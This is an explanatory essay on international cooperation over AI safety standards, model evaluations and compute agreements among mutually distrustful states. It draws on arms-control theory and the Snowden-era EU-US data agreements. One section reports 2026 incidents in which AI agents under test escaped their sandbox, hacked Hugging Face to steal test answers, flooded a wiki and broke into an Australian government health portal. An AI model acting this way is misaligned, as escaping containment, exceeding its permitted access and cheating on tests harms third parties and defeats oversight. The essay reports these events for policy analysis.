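# International cooperation on AI safety standards, evaluations and computing power when states distrust each other

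## What states are trying to share, and who takes part

International cooperation on AI safety means governments acting together to reduce the dangers of advanced AI systems. They are concerned mostly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Someone could use such a model to break into computer networks or help build a biological weapon, and a model can also cause harm that nobody intended. A company that releases a model in one country usually sells it in dozens of others, so no government can address all these dangers on its own. But the governments with the most to contribute compete with each other, spy on each other, or both, so each has to consider what the others will do with anything it shares.

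### Standards, tests and chips

A technical standard is a published specification or procedure that a standards body has adopted and that anyone can use to check a product or a test. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, lists what an organisation must have in place to manage its AI systems, such as risk assessments, named responsibilities and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. If a second country accepts that certificate without repeating the audit, this is called mutual recognition. Little in a standard is secret, but a country that adopts one relies on the good faith of the people who drafted it.

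An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In an evaluation exchange, governments share test methods, test results, access to models, or all three. In 2024, before the American company Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the British and American testing bodies both examined it and then published a joint report. Test results are more sensitive than the text of a standard, because results that show how a model could help an attacker are also useful to attackers.

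Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. In a compute agreement, states either supply chips to one another on conditions or limit how they use them. The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a supply agreement in May 2025, under which the Emirates would get advanced American chips and promised in return to stop American technology from leaking to third countries. Agreements between states to limit chip use have so far only been proposed. In both kinds of agreement, one state depends on what happens inside data centres on another's territory.

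### Who takes part

The United Kingdom opened the first state body for testing frontier models in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It has no legal power to demand a model, so it tests what developers let it test. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. By October 2026, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both institutes belong to a network of allied testing bodies that compare their methods. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers that the two institutes lack.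 Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it supervises the developers of general-purpose models and can require documents from them.

China has no single counterpart. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, share the oversight. Much of the technical knowledge is outside government, in research institutes and consultancies.

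AI standards come mainly from three bodies in Geneva. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write them in a joint committee. Their members are national standards organisations, many of which send company engineers to draft the standards. The third body, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. The UN itself is the widest forum, with a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, but it has no authority over the companies that build the models.

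### What governments can know

Those companies hold most of the information. Only they see a model's training, its internal tests and the resulting logs. A government can share with another government only what it has found out itself, what the law requires companies to report, and what companies choose to disclose. Most governments rely largely on these voluntary disclosures.

This matters most in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. In a 2026 Project Syndicate commentary carried by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some American states have passed such laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to find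 and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting and does not require them to tell a regulator.

Lee and Hedlin find a different gap in China, where the government has broad powers over its technology companies but some of its agencies lack the skill to judge an advanced model. The experts who have that skill work in private institutes, which cannot demand access to a model or to a company's internal logs, so they work with companies by consent. Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, is preparing a scheme with the developer Z.ai that would sort models into those safe to publish in full, those that need a gradual release to vetted researchers, and those that a developer should hold back until a review is complete.

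Funding does not make up for a lack of access to models. Lee and Hedlin put UK AISI's budget at almost $90 million a year and CAISI's at $15 million (the figure is $10 million in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). They also cite a count in which American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. UK AISI therefore has the larger budget but depends on foreign companies for almost all the models it tests.

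The US government also withholds some of what it learns about AI models. CAISI learns much from the developers who cooperate with it, but in June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. As a civilian agency, CAISI had been able to share findings with outside researchers, and analysts thought this unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. In November it was still not publishing. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that the White House has disclosed so little about its own voluntary testing process that American allies, Congress and the companies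 struggle to judge how rigorous it is.

Any competent institute can test a model once it is on sale, and it can examine the inner workings of an open-weight model, which anyone may download, without asking permission. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But almost no government can see what models do inside the company before release, which is where the trouble of 2026 began.

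### The incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet connection, only an internal server from which the agents could install software packages. The agents found an unknown flaw in that server, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, might have the test answers. They then broke into Hugging Face's production database and took the answers.

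Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own systems, reported it to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it did not then know which model had attacked it. Its staff could not use the leading commercial models to analyse the attack because those models' safety filters blocked the evidence, so they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. Its security team had noticed odd activity, but according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company discovered its responsibility only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If the target had been a ministry, its government would have had five days to suspect a foreign intelligence service.

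The later accounts left outsiders relying on OpenAI for part of the story. The company published a technical report on 26 August. Citing that report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded any warnings from weeks before the breach. In September OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as employees and the right to publish with few redactions. Nguyen welcomes this but objects that the companies have often paid the reviewers, and he expects American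 allies to doubt the system until its funding comes from elsewhere.

A smaller case followed on 4 September, when researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged a day later that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports the company's explanation that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears during training and testing. That is true, and a technical standard could fill the gap. But the lack of a standard does not explain the next case, in which there was an obvious party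 to inform.

OpenAI's security team had documented another incident more than three weeks before the company made that promise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of its agents' activity and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

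The agency's staff saw the email a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident as low in impact and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose job is to understand such events, learned of it the same day, after an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether anyone had told the institute. Australia made the breach public on 24 September. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

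The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days. It then knew for at least 29 days before Australia did, and the Australian government knew for 14 days before the announcement. OpenAI therefore accounts for most of the delay, but the Australian government had its own reasons to keep quiet. The security chief of Services Australia told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. This is a normal precaution while engineers repair a flaw, but it also meant that Australia did not warn other governments with similar portals during those two weeks.

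OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records, and the agency's own early brief reached the same view. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay in disclosure as well as the intrusion. Late disclosure damages trust because the injured party cannot tell whether the other side was unaware of the problem or hid it, and has to wonder what else it has not been told. The evidence suggests that OpenAI was unaware of the problem in the Hugging Face case, but it knew about the Medicare intrusion for at least four weeks before disclosing it.

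These events gave states a practical reason to cooperate. An American company's internal test can now do harm in a country whose government cannot see the test and has little power over the company. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for sustained talks between China and the United States. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Lee and Hedlin object that the governments can report only what they know, which for now is whatever their companies have told them. The shared danger also did not make the two sides less suspicious. Days before they agreed on the channel, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) said the main obstacle to any global approach was that each side regarded the other as the problem.

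Researchers can study how a loss of trust affects cooperation between states because it has happened before, most visibly after the 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. It is harder to tell whether states that stop trusting each other withdraw into national and regional rules, or announce that they will and carry on much as before. Some arrangements may not need trust if each side can check the other without taking its word. The cooperation possible between states that expect to stay rivals will depend on which mechanisms allow such checks and how far states can rely on them.

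## How distrust hinders cooperation, and when cooperation survives it

Andornino and Caffarena (2024) describe mistrust as a defining trait of international relations today. But the word covers several different worries, and a measure that eases one may not help with another, or may make it worse.

### Four kinds of distrust

The most familiar kind of distrust is about intentions, when a government thinks the other side would cheat if it could. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union feared the United States could use the Space Shuttle to drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. American officials worried that Soviet spacecraft on supposedly peaceful docking missions could destroy American ones, according to Vaynman and Volpe (2023) in *Dual Use Deception*.

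A government can also distrust another state's competence, believing that it means to keep a promise but doubting that it can. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain guaranteed France against a German attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes British cabinet papers from 1932 and 1933 warning that foreign inspectors would find some British war stocks dangerously low, and that France would then think the guarantee useless. France could have reached that conclusion without doubting British good faith.

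Distrust of constancy is the worry that a government that means its promise today will change its mind, or that its successor will. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three more East-West treaties that states had abandoned. But the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political change, such as a new leader or domestic unrest, sometimes makes an agreement possible. In her account, states that used to rely on informal understandings sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while states that expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

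The last kind of distrust is about the channel or equipment the parties use to deal with each other. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, sent inspectors to Iraq to check that it was giving up its weapons of mass destruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. An Iraqi government with no weapons of this kind would still have had a reason to keep such inspectors out.

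These worries reinforce each other but need different remedies. Checking whether a state complies helps against bad intentions, but it can't stop the next government from leaving the agreement. If the inspected state distrusts the inspectors or their instruments, more checking makes things worse.

### Trust as a belief about the other side

The political scientist Andrew Kydd examines the first kind of distrust in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. According to Wheeler (2008), Kydd defines trust as a belief that the other side would rather return one's cooperation than exploit it, and mistrust as the opposite belief. Since beliefs come in degrees, the practical question is how much trust a given agreement needs.

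In an assurance game, two states each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (keep to an agreement) or defect (break it). The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the state choosing the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −2 |
| Defect | 2 | 1 |

Both states like mutual cooperation best. Neither would cheat a partner that it knew to be cooperating, because 3 is more than 2. But a state that cooperates alone ends up with −2, and it has to choose without knowing. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability $p$, cooperating is the better choice when

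$$3p - 2(1-p) > 2p + 1(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ must be above 3/4. Two states that both want the agreement will therefore both break it if each thinks the other only 70% likely to keep it. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, calls this sort of outcome a missed opportunity: there was at least one agreement that the parties would have preferred to none.

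If verification gives early warning, a cheated state can respond before it suffers much harm. Its payoff then rises from −2 to 0.5, and the threshold falls to 1/3. A government can then sensibly cooperate even if it still thinks the other side will probably cheat, so verification makes the agreement possible without making either side more trusting.

Kydd describes another way to overcome distrust, in which a state changes the other's belief by doing something that would be too great a sacrifice for an aggressive state. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose often unilateral steps to disengage from Europe in the late 1980s persuaded even very suspicious Americans that the Soviet Union was no longer expansionist.

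Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects to this way of thinking about trust. The objection is that someone who keeps a promise only while it benefits them will break it when something better comes along, and relying on such a person is hardly trust. But a government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to predict the other side's behaviour, and Kydd's definition supplies a prediction. Still, Hollis's point exposes a limit of Kydd's model, in which cooperation lasts only as long as both sides' preferences do. The model therefore explains little about a state's doubts that the other side's preferences will last.

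The assurance game also applies only if neither state wants to cheat a cooperator. If the payoff for cheating one is 4 instead of 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other side does (4 against 3 if it cooperates, 1 against −2 if it doesn't). Trust alone then doesn't help, because a state that is certain the other will cooperate will still defect. Raising the cheated state's payoff from −2 to 0.5 doesn't help either, since it would still get 1 by defecting.

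Repetition can help. Suppose each state cooperates until the other cheats and then defects for good. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, when it could have had 3 every time. If $\delta$ is the weight that a state gives to the next round relative to this one, it does at least as well by cooperating when $\delta$ is at least 1/3. If the other state takes three rounds to notice, the cheating state gets 4 three times, and $\delta$ has to be at least 0.69. So slow detection can ruin an agreement that quick detection would have sustained. An expected change of government can do the same, because a state cares less about future rounds that may never happen.

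Penalties are the other remedy. If the expected penalty for cheating, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than 1, cheating yields less than 3 and the states are back in an assurance game. In their 1985 article *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that states can sustain cooperation by responding in kind, provided that they expect to keep dealing with each other and get reliable, quick information about what the others are doing. They also noted that this becomes harder with many states, because cheats are harder to identify and each state may leave the punishing to others.

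### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

In both games, then, better checking makes cooperation easier. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Arming is expensive. Two rivals could agree on whatever settlement their arms race would have led to and save the cost, so there should be some deal that both prefer to the race.
2. Each could gain by arming secretly while the other kept the deal. Each therefore needs a good enough chance of catching the other. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
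3. A state can meet that requirement by letting inspectors in. Fear of cheating is therefore not enough to explain why deals fail.
4. Inspectors may learn more than whether the state is complying, such as how a base is laid out or how good its other weapons are. If they learn too much, the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to arm against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the deal. Avoiding this is the security requirement.
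5. Sometimes the least monitoring that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow. No deal is then possible, although both sides would gain from one.

The model behind step 2 shows what decides how much monitoring a deal needs. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, $k$ its cost, and $G$ what a state gains by succeeding rather than suffering the punishment for cheating. Let $S$ be the value that the deal saves for both sides together, and $\tau$ the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. With $\delta$ as before, the state can be relied on not to arm secretly if

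$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k.$$

The left side is the reward for compliance that a cheating state expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. Weapons that a state can build quickly (high $\lambda$) or that would transform the balance of power (high $G$) need closer monitoring. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a little cheating shifts the balance of power less. The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, some level of inspection would always be enough for a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

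Iraq is the harshest of the historical cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and protecting Saddam. Captured recordings show him and his officials discussing whether particular inspections would endanger the regime. Senior officials in Washington took each refusal as evidence of hidden weapons, so Iraq's distrust of the inspections made the United States more suspicious of its intentions.

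Coe and Vaynman go further and say that without the trade-off, the United States could have confirmed that Iraq had disarmed, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This seems too strong, because they say themselves that Washington was already trying to have Saddam overthrown. It isn't clear that proof of disarmament would have been enough to prevent the war.

The interwar treaties fit the argument better. The great powers limited large warships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, which states could expand quickly from civilian factories and conscripts. Limits on these would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspectors because its stocks were low, and the United States feared that the Japanese would learn too much about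 its defences in the Philippines.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes soften the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. Both sides accepted that some cheating might go undetected.

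Some critics think this account is too charitable to the states involved. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that states with hostile aims will not limit weapons they consider critical to those aims, and that the US government usually avoids confronting violations because it fears losing the agreement. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), finds that states negotiate for advantage as well as for stability and disarmament, and that the Nixon administration pursued several of these purposes at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

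Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state bent on superiority should want it at the lowest cost, so the wish for superiority can't by itself explain why deals fail. This answers Maurer's point fairly well, but the think tank's less well, because their model assumes that states punish cheating once it is discovered. If a government would rather not know about cheating, or knows and does nothing, better monitoring won't deter anyone. Egel and Vaynman, in War on the Rocks (2021), reply that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand how violations affect agreements. This counts against the view that hostility rules out agreement, though it doesn't show that punishment is reliable.

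### When civilian and military uses look alike

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is what they call integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector may learn about other weapons and products.

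They classified 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 episodes:

| | Few uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell from civilian | 2 episodes, such as long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 episodes, such as warships. Inspections are risky, but states need fewer of them |
| Military use hard to tell from civilian | 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology. States need inspections and can often tolerate them | 5 episodes, such as drones and cyber weapons. States need inspections and cannot tolerate them |

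Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the dead zone. The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they regard as flawed because states can't properly verify it.

Nuclear technology fell outside the dead zone because it is isolated from other military technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. But inspecting the plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal civilian nuclear technology. They mentioned no wider military danger, and they saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

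The obvious objection is that politics explains all this better than technology does. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79 as superpower relations worsened. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled over which spacecraft counted as weapons well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In June of that year, the same two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles, which were easy to tell from civilian rockets. The comparison is good evidence because the political climate was nearly the same in both cases.

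Explanations differ for why the missile talks of the early 1970s succeeded after a proposed freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit satellite surveillance, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962. They attribute the change to the Soviet Union moving its missiles into silos and launching its larger space rockets from separate, well-known sites. Satellite surveillance and these Soviet changes probably both helped. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states can make a technology easier to control by changing how they build and deploy it.

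They were pessimistic about AI, expecting military systems to be indistinguishable from civilian ones without access to their inner workings. They thought states would refuse that access because the same technology would be used in so much else. This prediction comes from their theory, not from the 29 episodes. Their data exclude technologies, such as the microprocessor, that only form part of a weapon or improve its performance. They also treat AI as software, whereas the proposals for verifying limits on compute start from physical chips and data centres.

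One suggestion for technologies in the dead zone is that states agree to limit their behaviour but not their capabilities. A state would promise not to do certain things, and the others would watch for the effects of a violation. This requires no inspectors, but the others can respond only after the damage is done.

### Sharing secrets through an international body

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting a state and telling its rival only whether it was complying. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that a body that can keep secrets could also help governments share intelligence about other states' violations. A government that would like to expose a violation keeps quiet when the evidence might reveal a spy or an intercepted line, because it would then lose the source. The violator goes unpunished. If an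 international body can analyse the intelligence and act on it without circulating it widely, the government can share what it knows at less risk.

Carnegie and Carson tested whether states share more intelligence with an international agency that can protect it, using all known cases of nuclear proliferation and new data on when states disclosed intelligence. After the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But the agency's inspection powers also grew after the Gulf War, so better secrecy may not be the only reason the number fell.

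However, everyone now has to trust the intermediary. A state that supplies intelligence can quietly influence whom the body investigates by choosing what to pass on, and the accused state may never see the evidence. Carnegie and Carson accept that the arrangement gives states this leverage and conflicts with the openness expected of international organisations. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, sees risks for both verification bodies and intelligence agencies, but considers intelligence sharing critical to effective verification. The best protection is for the body to have its own inspectors, who can treat a tip as a reason to inspect, not as proof. The body must also be able to keep national spies out of its teams, since Iraq had good reason to distrust UNSCOM's inspectors.

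### What a revelation adds to a suspicion

Governments sometimes prefer to keep a violation secret. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicity often weakens international rules, because it shows other states that cheating is more common than they had thought and makes the cheating look more threatening. When governments that enforce the rules understand this, they publicise violations selectively.

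Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore made a related argument about the 2013 disclosures of American surveillance in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Hypocrisy*. In their view, the disclosures told allied governments little new, because these governments already assumed that the United States spied widely, and some of them helped. But as long as nobody could prove the spying, they could act as if they did not know about it, and the United States could promote rules for others that it did not follow itself. The published documents took that option away. A government that carried on as before now had to explain to its own voters why it tolerated spying that everyone knew about.

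The assurance game shows how public anger can end cooperation without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose a government thinks its partner is 80% likely to cooperate, which is above the 75% threshold for cooperating itself. Documents then appear that confirm what it already believed, so its estimate stays at 80%. But its voters are angry, and this reduces its payoff from any further cooperation by 0.5, whatever the partner does. The threshold rises to 87.5%, and the government stops cooperating. If the reduction is 1, no degree of trust is enough.

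Governments often follow their interests, and embarrassment often passes, so the damage in the example may not last. But a government may have to decide while the damage is still severe, and some decisions also need a parliament's vote or a court's ruling. If Farrell and Finnemore are right, exposure should do most harm to agreements that need public consent and least to those that governments can carry on in secret.

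## What the Snowden disclosures did to agreements on data

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The first stories showed that the NSA was collecting the call records of millions of Americans and, through a programme called PRISM, obtaining foreigners' emails, chats and files from nine American companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. PRISM rested on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Later stories described British taps on undersea cables, an effort to weaken encryption standards, and American spying on EU offices, Brazil's president and the phone of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel.

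The Snowden disclosures are a good test of whether revelations about surveillance break up international cooperation. The documents were genuine, new stories appeared for months, and the offended governments were mostly allies with many agreements they could withdraw from.

### Safe Harbor and its two successors

Under EU law, companies may send personal data freely to a country outside the EU only if the European Commission has found that the country protects it adequately. The United States has no general privacy law, so in 2000 the Commission accepted a scheme called Safe Harbor, in which American companies promised to follow a list of privacy principles and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish those that broke the promise. Companies did not have to follow the principles where American national security law required otherwise.

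Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection commissioner in June 2013 that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. The commissioner declined to investigate because the European Commission had already accepted Safe Harbor. An Irish court referred the question to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which annulled Safe Harbor in October 2015 in the judgment known as Schrems I. The Court required protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. It also held that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of communications violates the core of the right to privacy, and that people must have some legal remedy. Formally, the Court faulted the Commission for never establishing what limits American law put on surveillance. The EU and the United States could therefore treat the problem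 as a lack of assurances.

In January 2014 President Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to give foreigners some of the privacy protections that Americans had, and limited the use of data collected in bulk to six purposes. As part of Privacy Shield, the agreement that replaced Safe Harbor in July 2016, American officials gave written assurances about surveillance and created an ombudsperson in the State Department to take complaints from Europeans. Congress also gave Europeans a limited right to sue American agencies for misusing their data.

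The Court annulled Privacy Shield in July 2020, in Schrems II, this time after examining American law itself. It found that Section 702 and the presidential order governing surveillance abroad did not limit collection to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies. Both agreements failed because of surveillance and inadequate redress, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) notes, and not because of how companies handled data.

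But the Court upheld a second legal route, standard contractual clauses approved by the Commission, in which the company receiving the data promises European-level protection. Companies using these clauses now had to check whether the destination country's law would let the recipient keep that promise. Most transfers continued on this basis, at some legal risk. In 2023 the Irish commissioner fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers made under such clauses.

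The third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, depends on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. Mondaq's *June Data Wrap* (2026) lists the order's three guarantees for Europeans: intelligence agencies' access to their data is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, the agencies' compliance is subject to oversight, and a new Data Protection Review Court can investigate and resolve complaints. On paper, this answered both of the Court of Justice's objections. But Congress did not write any of these guarantees into Section 702, and a later president can revoke the order.

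Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Data Privacy Framework. He sits on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in his own name (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the new review court was not independent and that American agencies still collected data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It found sufficient limits on removing the review court's judges, and held that bulk collection does not need approval in advance if a court can review it afterwards. It assessed American law as it stood in July 2023 and left later changes to the Commission, which must monitor them.

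Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the higher court to set aside the judgment and annul the framework itself (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considers the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington, which seems right given what has happened there since 2023.

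### The American safeguards in late 2026

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews American counter-terrorism surveillance, and the framework gives it the job of checking each year how the complaints system works. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left one Republican and no quorum, and disrupted the yearly review (Satish, 2026, *Third Time's the Charm?*). Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, said in an interview published by Just Security that Europe had relied substantially on the board's independent reporting for assurance about American safeguards.

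LeBlanc and a colleague sued and won in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal. It then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case about the FTC (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). A panel had heard the arguments by 17 November 2026, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

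The board has continued to operate with only one member, Beth Williams. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a July 2026 meeting at which she discussed the board's role in the framework with Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible. It also lists a staff report concluding that Section 702 remains among the country's most valuable tools and that the reforms made since 2023 are helping privacy. Senator Ron Wyden called the report a Trump appointee's request for more warrantless spying, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Even if the report is accurate, it may do little to reassure Europeans who know what happened to the board's other members.

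On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in the FTC case, Trump v. Slaughter, that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The European Commission's 2023 decision had cited their protection from dismissal as a reason to trust American enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). A month later the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, asked the European Commission to examine whether the framework was still valid, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026). noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, had already declared the framework dead in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026).

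The officials in charge disagree. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes the Commission's Louisa Klingvall, who said in November that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and not government access to data. She is right that the FTC does not supervise intelligence agencies, and government access brought down both earlier agreements. But the Data Protection Review Court is also part of the executive branch. If the president must be free to remove officials who exercise executive power, its judges' independence can be challenged on the same grounds.

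Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Surveillance continued because a secret court had authorised another year of it in March, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). Rijo's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026) reports that the government had to publish the court's ruling by 13 September and had not done so when a privacy group sued on 24 November. The director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). Most of the argument in Congress concerns searches for Americans' messages. Europeans have seen the law lapse with little effect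 on surveillance, and they cannot read the court's latest assessment of it.

Even so, the framework was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participating organisations. Latombe was waiting for a decision and Schrems was drafting another challenge. The stakes are higher than in the earlier annulments. Satish points to a January 2025 judgment that ordered the Commission to pay an individual damages for an unlawful transfer, a precedent that could encourage mass claims if the framework is annulled.

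### Brazil, Germany and keeping data at home

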